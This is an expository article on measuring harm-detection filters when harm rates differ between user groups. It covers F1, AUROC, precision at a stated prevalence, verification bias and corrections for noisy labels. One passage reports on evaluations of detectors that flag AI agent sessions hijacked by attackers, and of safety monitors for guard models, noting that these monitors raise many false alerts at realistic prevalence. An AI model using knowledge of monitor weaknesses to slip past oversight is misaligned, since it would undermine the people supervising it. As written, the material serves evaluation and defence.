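If the best F1 in one group is 0.80, a filter tuned for F1 flags messages with at least a 40% chance of being harmful, which allows up to 1.5 false flags for each additional true one. If the best F1 in another group is 0.20, the threshold is 10%, which allows up to 9. A company that tunes its filter for F1 in each group would flag a message with a 20% chance of being harmful in the second group and let an equally risky message through in the first. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding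 that users in the second group mind false flags less, because the thresholds depend on prevalence and on how well the filter separates harmful messages from benign ones.

The threshold can also depend on the other items in a batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. A filter that maximises F1 would flag it if it had the highest probability in its batch. But in a large batch where every other item had a 50% probability, the best F1 would be close to 2/3, and the item would need a probability of about 33% to be flagged.

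When a classifier has learned nothing and gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1, however rare the positives are. But developers usually find the threshold by trial on labelled data. For an uninformative classifier, Lipton and colleagues show that a threshold far too high has a constant chance of looking best until the sample exceeds roughly (1 − π)/π² items. At group B's prevalence of π = 0.1%, that is nearly a million labelled messages. Tuning for F1 on a small sample could therefore produce a filter that flags almost nothing, which is as useless as the theoretical optimum of flagging everything.

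### What makes a measure "proper"

F1 also fails two criteria that some medical statisticians use to judge performance measures. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, assess 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a disease or another outcome. They argue that a measure should be proper, meaning that no incorrect set of probabilities can score better on average than the correct one. It should also have a clear focus, either describing statistical performance alone or evaluating decisions while taking proper account of the costs of each kind of error. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

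The 2024 preprint *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* includes a simulation in which the outcome has a prevalence of 30% and the decision threshold is a probability of 10%. With the correct probabilities, F1 averages 0.50. When the researchers distort the probabilities by doubling the log odds, F1 rises to 0.56. Accuracy and balanced accuracy also improve, but net benefit, which weights false flags by the odds of the decision threshold, gets worse.

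The same thing happens with real patients. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model and compared the results at a threshold of 10%, which clinicians often use to decide on more extensive surgery.

| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
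|---|---|---|
| Brier score (mean squared error, lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The probabilities became more accurate, yet F1 fell. The sensitivities and specificities imply that the recalibrated model finds 13 more cancers and recommends extensive surgery for 105 more women with benign tumours, or about eight for each additional cancer. The clinicians' 10% threshold means accepting up to nine such recommendations per additional cancer, so the change is a slight improvement by their standard. However, an F1 of 0.818 implies a limit of only about 1.4. The limit for balanced accuracy is about 1.1 here because nearly half the patients had cancer. In group B, balanced accuracy would instead tolerate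 far too many false flags.

Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by maximising Youden's J, since this implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues' result puts the best threshold for F1 at half the maximum F1, so F1 is not generally safe from distortion when the threshold equals the prevalence, as the Van Calster preprint suggests it is. The simulation can't be used to distinguish the two rules, because half the maximum F1 was about 0.28 and the prevalence was 0.30.

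Sensitivity and specificity are also improper by the same definition, but the review still allows researchers to report them together as descriptive measures, alongside calibration and net benefit. Properness matters most when a filter outputs probabilities and someone has chosen a threshold based on costs. If a vendor supplies only yes-or-no flags, an evaluator has no probabilities to distort, so the two error rates are the natural starting point.

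### Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation

Some researchers try to fix F1's problems with macro-F1, which Collot and colleagues compute as the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and benign items. This makes it irrelevant which class counts as positive, but the score still depends on prevalence. In group B, the example filter has an F1 of 0.995 on benign messages and 0.15 on harmful ones, so the average of 0.57 doesn't reflect its performance on either class.

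Macro-F1 can also mean the average F1 across several labels, such as the categories of harm in a moderation service. Rare labels have the most influence on this average. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, with prevalences of 50% and 10%, and an uninformative classifier that flags everything. Its macro-F1 is 0.42. Perfect predictions on the rare label would raise this to 0.84, but perfect predictions on the common label would raise it only to 0.59. When they tuned a system for tagging biomedical articles to maximise macro-F1, it applied several very rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents, and this problem was not visible in the overall score. The equivalent in a moderation service would be a classifier that flags a third of all traffic for a rare category of harm.

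The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between flags and true labels, each coded as 0 or 1. With *q* as the flag rate, it equals

J × √[π(1 − π) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

Unlike F1, this metric uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and a filter that flags at random scores zero at any prevalence. But the score falls when harm is very rare or very common. The example filter gets 0.85 in group A and 0.27 in group B. The metric is therefore unsuitable for comparing groups, though it is a reasonable summary for comparing two filters on the same items.

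### Where F1 is a reasonable choice

Developers of safety filters have a good reason to avoid accuracy as a metric. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter for Chinese text, uses F1 as its core metric because accuracy "can be misleading on imbalanced safety datasets". Accuracy is misleading in group B, where a filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99.9% and an F1 of zero. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports F1 throughout its main comparisons of filters for financial, medical and legal content.

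These papers mostly compare several filters on the same test items, where a higher F1 means a better balance of precision and sensitivity. The ranking may still reverse on live traffic, as it did for the two judges. F1 is safest when one filter has both higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate, because that filter then has the higher F1 at every prevalence, but those two rates are already enough to show that it is better.

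F1 also makes sense when correctly ignored items are so numerous or so poorly defined that counting them is uninformative. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, give document retrieval, fraud detection and the linking of database records as examples, and contrast them with medical diagnosis, where correctly classifying healthy people can matter as well. A safety filter may resemble either kind of task. The millions of innocent accounts never opened are irrelevant to investigators searching a huge archive for fraud rings, but when a filter blocks messages, every benign message it lets through means a user was served properly.

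Their paper also offers a version of F1 that is easier to interpret. F-star, which equals F1/(2 − F1), is the number of harmful items flagged divided by the number of items that are harmful, flagged or both. For the example filter, it is 76% in group A and 8% in group B. F-star always ranks filters in the same order as F1, so it also depends on prevalence.

A published F1 is still useful to readers who also know the sensitivity and the share of harmful items in the test set. They can recover the false positive rate:

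F = [π/(1 − π)] × [2T/F1 − 1 − T]

With that, they can calculate the precision to expect in any other group if the error rates are the same there, which they cannot do from F1 alone.

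## Comparing classifiers over all thresholds

Sensitivity, the false positive rate and F1 all describe a filter at one threshold. Researchers and vendors often compare filters before anyone has chosen a threshold, so they plot a curve over all thresholds and report the area under it. They commonly use the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve, and only the area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence.

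### How the two curves are built

To draw either curve, an evaluator sorts the labelled items by score and lowers the threshold so that each step flags one more item. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate after each step. The curve moves up when the newly flagged item is harmful and right when the item is benign. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity over the same steps.

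The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Evaluators usually calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, as average precision. They take the precision at the threshold that just flags each harmful item, then average these values.

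Suppose a classifier scores six items which, from highest score to lowest, are harmful, harmful, benign, harmful, benign and benign. Eight of the nine harmful-benign pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Precision at the three harmful items is 1, 1 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.92. If we replace each benign item with 100 benign items that have the same score, the AUROC is still 0.89 because the share of correctly ordered pairs hasn't changed. But flagging the third harmful item now means flagging 100 benign ones too, so precision there drops to 3/103 and average precision drops to 0.68.

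In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) did the same on a larger scale. They took 100 positive and 100 negative simulated scores and repeated each negative score 99 times, which lowered prevalence from 50% to 1%. The AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking has an average precision close to the prevalence, so the baseline also fell, from about 0.5 to about 0.01. The lower score is therefore far above its baseline, while the higher one is less than twice its baseline.

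The ROC curve stays the same when prevalence changes because neither of its axes depends on prevalence. The example filter is therefore at the same point on the ROC curve in groups A and B, but it is much lower on the precision-recall plot in group B.

Some filters built on language models output only "safe" or "unsafe", without a score. *TWGuard* (2026) used the probability of the model's first word as a score, and chose AUPRC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold either, and AUPRC still depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. If an evaluator has only the "safe" or "unsafe" outputs, the ROC curve has a single point between its two corners, and the area under the straight lines joining them equals balanced accuracy.

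### What AUPRC rewards

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that many false positives can still be a low false positive rate when negatives are plentiful, so AUROC can look deceptively good. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the conclusion that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing models. Of the 424 papers they found that made this claim, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that had never made it. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, but add that no AUROC value, however high, shows that a model is useful.

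McDermott and colleagues' first theorem puts the two areas in the same form. Pick a harmful item at random and set the threshold at its score. Let F be the false positive rate at that threshold and *q* the flag rate. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/*q*

The second line follows from Bayes' rule, because the share of flags that are false is (1 − π)F/*q*. AUPRC therefore divides each false positive rate by the flag rate. This gives the most weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where the filter flags very little.

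Swapping a benign item with the harmful item just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it usually raises average precision more near the top. If half of the items down to the swap are harmful in both cases, a swap at rank 10 raises average precision about 90 times as much as one at rank 1,000.

(The paper's second theorem states that the higher swap always gains more, which isn't quite right. Suppose the ranking starts with ten benign items, followed by eleven harmful ones, one benign and one harmful. Correcting the lower mistake raises average precision by 0.0020, and correcting the higher one by only 0.0008. The rule does hold if precision never rises further down the ranking, which is roughly how a useful filter behaves.)

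The third theorem applies this to two groups. If scores are calibrated, a group with little harm has few high scores, so the other group fills most of the top of a combined ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that as prevalence in one group approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most is almost certainly in the higher-prevalence group. They assume perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group and acknowledge that this is restrictive.

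The theorem's zero-prevalence limit is a bigger weakness than its calibration assumption. With a fixed number of items, a group whose prevalence approaches zero ends up with no harmful items, and its benign items all score close to zero. Every remaining mistake is in the other group, so the best correction for AUROC would be in that group too. The theorem doesn't distinguish the two metrics in that limit, so the case against AUPRC has to depend on the weights in the first theorem and on experiments.

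The main experiment simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, with 200 items per group, the researchers corrected 50 mistakes, each time choosing the correction that most improved the overall metric. Choosing by AUPRC clearly favoured the 5% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both about equally. In a more realistic version, with 100 items per group, they repeatedly shuffled nearby scores and kept the best of 15 shuffles. Here, optimising for AUPRC lowered the 1% group's AUROC. However, the 1% group has only one or two harmful items in these samples, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the effect is.

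McDermott and colleagues found mixed results on real data. They trained many models on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and hospital deaths, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than models with a high overall AUROC did. They found no consistent pattern where the groups had similar prevalence, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group where the prevalence ratio was larger. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the size of the effect was 0.905. The largest ratio was only 2.8, compared with 50 for groups A and B.

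McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when a model has to serve several groups fairly. But AUROC gives each message equal weight, regardless of group. Suppose groups A and B send the same number of messages, and group A sends 98% of the harmful ones. The combined AUROC then mostly measures how well the filter ranks group A's harmful messages. If the combined AUROC were 0.95 and the filter started giving random scores to group B's harmful messages, it would only fall to about 0.94. Evaluators should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each group.

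Even when AUROC is calculated separately for each group, it can hide a difference that users would notice. If every score in group B were higher by the same amount, the AUROC within group B wouldn't change, but the filter would flag more of the group's benign messages at the company's threshold. Each group's AUROC shows how well the filter could do with a threshold suited to that group, not how it treats the group at the threshold in use.

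### High AUROC, mostly false flags

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), by contrast, warn against relying on AUROC in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They study detectors that read records of AI agents' sessions and flag those in which an attacker has taken control. They audited eleven earlier evaluations. Positives made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both classes, and none of the evaluations varied this share. The audit wasn't a systematic review, but it suggests that testing at realistic prevalence is uncommon in this area.

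The researchers then tested several detectors themselves. The table shows four, at thresholds meant to catch 80% of the positives in the training data. The monitor had no training, but its threshold was set on the same data.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision at 2% prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
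| Regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.382 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Language-model monitor | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.769 | 0.173 | 0.083 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one at 2% prevalence. On the test set, where about half the sessions were positive, its precision would have been about 0.80.

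Precision also depends on which benign sessions are in the test. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are benign sessions chosen to be difficult. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. In the test set, 27% of benign sessions are hard negatives, which gives the 0.076. Going from only ordinary to only hard benign sessions lowers precision as much as cutting the odds of harm by more than two-thirds. Correcting for prevalence can't remove this kind of difference between groups, which can also affect AUROC.

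### Precision at a stated prevalence

One remedy is to recalculate precision with Bayes' rule at a stated prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that a detector's average precision was 0.955 in two pools of data where 100% and 82% of items were positive, but 0.183 in a third pool with 10.5% positives. The value predicted with Bayes' rule for the third pool was 0.177. This test slightly favors the prediction, which used the sensitivity measured in that same pool.

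*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can tell that an AI agent's early steps are leading to something unethical, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%. The 8% is based on the share of malicious queries in chatbot traffic, which the developers acknowledge is only a proxy. On the balanced benchmark, Gemma3-27B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815), but at 8% prevalence its precision was 0.349 and GPT-5.4's was 1.000. The benchmark also reports the miss rate, which is sensible because GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical cases and Gemma3-27B only 14%.

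To compare groups, the evaluator should use the same prevalence for all of them. At 2.55%, the average prevalence of groups A and B, the example filter has a precision of 0.70 in both. Precision at a shared prevalence contains no more information than the likelihood ratio, but a moderation team will probably find it easier to understand. To plan staffing, the team needs each group's real prevalence, or a range if nobody knows it. Abbasi and colleagues, for instance, report results at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

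### Average precision at a reference prevalence

The same correction works for the whole precision-recall curve. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, fix a reference prevalence π₀ and calculate

calibrated precision = true flags / (true flags + *w* × false flags), where *w* = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

To restate group A's result at group B's prevalence of 0.1%, *w* is about 52.6. Group A's 950 false flags then count as 49,950, and its precision becomes 4,500 / 54,450 = 0.08, the same as in group B. Doing this at every threshold and averaging gives a calibrated average precision, which is what the table of detectors above reports. ("Calibrated" refers here only to the prevalence, not to the accuracy of predicted probabilities.)

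An older method is to discard items at random until the test set has the desired prevalence. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with their formula on card fraud data with 0.17% positives, and the formula's result was very close to the average of 1,000 random samples. Discarding items also wastes data. When Abbasi and colleagues tried it in an earlier version of their study, the uncertainty interval for one detector was about two and a half times as wide.

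The value of π₀ can change which filter looks best, so evaluators should choose it before seeing the results. On four datasets with under 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that setting π₀ to 0.5 produced model rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary average precision. This makes sense because a high π₀ gives false flags very little weight. They recommend a realistic value, such as the average prevalence when comparing groups, or a value both sides agree on in advance for a contract with a client.

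In the table of detectors, the language-model monitor has a higher AUROC and higher precision at the chosen thresholds than the regression on behaviour, but a much lower calibrated average precision. The regression must therefore be better than the monitor near the top of its ranking and worse further down. A team with time to review only a few sessions might prefer the regression, while one that needs to catch most hijacked sessions would prefer the monitor.

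Calibrated average precision is suitable for comparing groups when reviewers work down a ranked list within each group and no threshold has been set. Evaluators should calculate it separately for each group, using the same π₀. If they calculated it on a combined ranking, it would still give extra weight to the top, where most items come from the group with more harm.

### Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

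Both areas include thresholds that no company would use. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Yet a filter for group B has to work in that region. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) therefore argues for judging safety detectors at very low false positive rates, as privacy researchers already do using rates below 0.1%.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares a guard model and two fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers set each classifier's threshold by its false positive rate on real chat traffic, then measured sensitivity on 105 requests that the monitored model had answered.

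| False positive rate | Original guard | Fine-tuned version D | Fine-tuned version H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original guard catches two-thirds of these requests at 10% and none at 0.1%. Version H is clearly better than version D at 0.1%, but the two are practically equal at 1% and 10%. Comparing them at a single fixed rate could hide that difference, so reporting results at several rates is worthwhile.

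The actual false positive rate often differs from the intended one. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a phishing filter whose threshold, chosen on validation data to keep the false positive rate under 1%, wrongly flagged 1.94% of legitimate emails in the test. A more cautious statistical method for setting the threshold reduced this to 0.51%. The rate also depends on the kind of benign traffic. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, thresholds that flagged 1% of real chats in the guard study flagged 9.4% of prompts with version D and 4.8% with version H. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds separately on curated prompts and on real users' prompts, and reports the false positive rate each produces on new prompts. Comparisons between groups also require measuring the actual rate in each group, because a threshold that gives 1% in one may not in another.

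Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a minimum sensitivity or specificity. They write that requiring a test to find at least 90% of cancers could lead to very different decision thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, even though the requirement sounds reasonable. They object for the same reason to the partial AUROC, the area under only the part of the curve that meets such a minimum. Their argument applies to groups A and B, where the same two error rates produce about one false flag for every five true ones in A but 11 false flags for every true one in B. A company that accepts the ratio in A may well refuse the one in B.

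This is a convincing argument against using a fixed rate to choose a threshold, but a weaker one against using it to describe how well a filter separates harmful from benign messages. Sensitivity at the same false positive rate shows how much harm the filter would catch in each group if benign users in both had the same chance of a false flag per message. That is useful when each group can have its own threshold. If one threshold has to serve everyone, this comparison is hypothetical, and it is fairer to compare the two error rates at the shared threshold.

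## Estimating harm rates and error rates from few labels

Every comparison so far has assumed that the filter's error rates in each group are known. But a company has to estimate them by paying people to label items, and where harm is rare, almost all items in a random sample are benign.

### How many labels each rate needs

Reviewers would have to label about 2,000 randomly sampled messages to find 100 harmful ones in group A, where 5% are harmful, and about 100,000 in group B, where 0.1% are. A sample of 10,000 from group B would contain about ten harmful messages. If the filter flagged nine of ten, its estimated sensitivity would be 0.90, but the 95% Wilson interval (a confidence interval for proportions that works well in small samples) would run from 0.60 to 0.98. If it flagged 90 of 100, the interval would run from 0.83 to 0.94. An evaluator needs about 200 harmful messages from each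 group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one and 80% in the other. Finding that many in group B would take about 200,000 random labels.

The false positive rate is much easier to estimate. A random sample of 3,000 messages from group B would include about 30 false flags, which gives an interval of 0.7% to 1.4%. Labelling a random sample of flagged messages gives a narrower interval. The company knows from its logs that the filter flags 1.089% of group B's messages, so it only has to estimate what share of those flags are wrong. If 41 of 500 sampled flags were correct, the false positive rate would be 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.97% to 1.02%.

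Missed harm is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful. After no events in *n* tries, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 0.1%, the same as group B's overall prevalence. At that limit, the filter would miss 99 harmful messages per 100,000 while catching 90, so its sensitivity could be as low as about 48%. If one in every 9,900 unflagged messages is harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain none about three times out of four.

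Test sets of difficult examples help find weaknesses, but they don't solve the problem of estimating rates from few labels. OpenAI supplements its measurements of live traffic with conversations chosen as likely to make its models fail, and cautions that error rates on these conversations don't represent average traffic.

### When reviewers see only flagged items

Moderators mostly look at flagged items. If nobody labels the unflagged ones, the filter will have caught every harmful item the company knows about, so its apparent sensitivity will be 100%.

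Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive test only after a positive screening result, so they rarely discover the cases that screening missed. According to reviews cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised, and it affected 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

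In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction that handles positive and negative results separately. Within each group of results, it applies the share of harmful items among the labelled items to the unlabelled ones. If reviewers label every flagged message in group B and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, the estimated number of harmful unflagged messages is ten times the number found in that sample.

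| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,089 | 98,911 |
| Labelled | 1,089 | 9,891 |
| Found harmful | 90 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 90 | 10 |

Computed from the labelled messages alone, sensitivity would be 90/91, or 99%, and the false positive rate would be 999/10,889, or 9.2%. Both are too high because the sample contains all the flagged messages but few of the unflagged ones. Counting each labelled unflagged message ten times corrects sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 1.0%.

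The correction assumes that an item's chance of being labelled depends only on the filter's result. If reviewers had picked the unflagged messages from user complaints, the sample would contain unusually many harmful ones, and multiplying by ten would overestimate the missed harm. The correction is more complicated when a company runs several filters, because any of them can send an item to review. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a paper on prostate screening, describes a version of the method for three tests.

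Even when the assumption holds, one or two missed cases can change the corrected figure a lot. The reviewers in the example had a 35% chance of finding no missed harmful messages, which would have given a sensitivity of 100%, and a 19% chance of finding two, which would have given 82%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe the same problem in cancer screening. In their example of 500 patients, the corrected sensitivity is 87% if biopsies reveal one missed cancer and 77% if they reveal two. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

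In their simulations of a study of 5,000 people, with a true AUROC of 0.75 and definitive results for only a tenth of the participants, the corrected AUROC mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as precise as a study of 100 people with definitive results for everyone.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more harm with the same number of labels by labeling more items where harm is more likely. In stratified sampling, an evaluator divides items into bands by their score, labels a random sample from each band, and weights each band's result by the number of items in the band. A poor score wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

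*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested stratified sampling as a way for platforms to meet an EU duty to report the accuracy of automated moderation. A keyword filter applied to 1.7 million comments from news sites had an accuracy of nearly 95% but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Estimating that 33% required an estimate of the share of toxic comments among those the filter had passed, which was 4.1%. Stratified sampling estimated this share to within a fifth of its value with as few as half the labels that random sampling needed. The best practical design used a separate language model to score the comments and divided them by score into bands of equal size. A small pilot sample was labeled in each band, and most of the remaining labels went to the bands where the pilot labels varied most.

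Estimating group B's missed harm to within a fifth would take about 950,000 random labels, so halving the work isn't enough. Stratifying by score can save more than half of the labels, but only if the missed harm is concentrated at certain scores. Suppose the filter misses 100 harmful messages out of a million, and 80 of them are among the 10,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. With 10,000 random labels, the estimate of those 100 missed messages has a standard error of about 99. Splitting the labels equally between the 10,000 messages just below the threshold and everything else lowers it to about 63, which would otherwise take nearly 25,000 random labels. Most of the remaining error comes from the 20 harmful messages that the filter scored as clearly benign, because finding just one of them would add 196 to the estimate. Stratifying by a different classifier's scores may help,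 because that classifier may not miss the same messages.

Pinterest uses a related method every day to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company selects items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by their risk score, then gives less weight in the estimate to items that were more likely to be selected. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as in one drawn by views alone. The same sample gives a separate estimate for each viewer country, which helps in comparing groups, but a small country will contribute few items unless the whole sample is large.

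Using a risk score to select items for labeling can make an estimate more precise, but relying too heavily on the score makes it less precise. In the Pinterest team's simulation with 10,000 labels, including the score in the selection probabilities narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few items with very small chances of selection dominated the estimate.

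### Correcting the flag rate

A company that knows its filter's error rates can estimate prevalence from the flag rate without labelling anything new. The flag rate is πT + (1 − π)F, where T is sensitivity and F is the false positive rate. Solving for π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flag rate − F) / (T − F)

The denominator is Youden's J, the slope of measured prevalence against true prevalence. For group B, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which matches the true prevalence of 0.1%.

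This result depends on knowing F very precisely. If the false positive rate were 1.05% instead of 1.00%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of about 0.04%. At 1.10%, the estimate would be negative. Sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 would only lower the estimate from 0.100% to 0.095%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule for their estimator of failure rates in language models that also applies here. The rule is that a small error in F causes (1 − π)/π times as much bias as an equally large error in T, which is 999 times as much in group B.

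To estimate F to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 152,000 random benign messages. They could instead label 100,000 random messages and count the harmful ones directly, which would give a prevalence of 0.1% with an interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%.

Labelling a sample of flags is a cheaper alternative. The share of all messages that are harmful and flagged equals the flag rate times precision, and also equals prevalence times sensitivity, so

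π = flag rate × precision / T

With the 500 labelled flags from earlier and a sensitivity of 0.90, this gives a prevalence of 0.10%, with an interval of about 0.07% to 0.13%. Uncertainty about sensitivity widens that range, but the estimate doesn't rely on subtracting two nearly equal numbers, where a small error could ruin the result. The labelled flags have to come from the group being measured, because precision depends on prevalence.

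*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a correction based on little data. In a sample of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's estimated specificity of 96.9% came from another study with only 32 HIV-negative participants, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people.

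Many published prevalence intervals ignore uncertainty in the error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize coronavirus surveys for this and add that the Rogan-Gladen estimator often gives negative values. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertain error rates but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

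### Error rates borrowed from another group

Error rates measured in the group with the most labels can give a wrong prevalence estimate for another group. Suppose a third group, C, has the same prevalence as group B, and the filter has the same sensitivity in both, but its false positive rate in group C is 1.2% because members use more slang. The filter flags 1.289% of group C's messages. With group B's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 0.32%, so harmful messages appear more than three times as common in group C as in group B.

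*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the same shortcut can reverse a comparison. In the study, larger models judged the exam answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The correction increased the error because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which reflects the real uncertainty but is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

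Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, and treating a large difference as a warning. A small difference is not enough to justify sharing error rates. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma clearly behind, although the two models were practically equal. The check is even weaker when harm is rare. Group C's J is only 0.002 lower than group B's, a difference no realistic sample would detect. Evaluators should compare false positive rates directly. A few hundred labelled flags from each group are enough to do this.

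### Labels made by language models

Language models can now label samples far too large for people to label. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, and its developers report that this costs about 95% less than human review. But the model also makes errors, and the same arithmetic applies as for the filter. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would label 0.19% of items as harmful, nearly twice the true rate.

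There are several ways to correct for errors in a model's labels using a small set of human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula adjusts the measured rate using the model's error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the model's measured rate on the large set and adds the average difference between human and model labels on the small set. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight if they are unreliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, Rogan–Gladen has the highest variance of the three and PPI++ has the lowest. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

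For group B, Chen and colleagues' formulas give these approximate standard errors with 2,000 randomly chosen human labels, the labeller just described and an unlimited number of model labels:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.071 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.082 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.074 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.054 |

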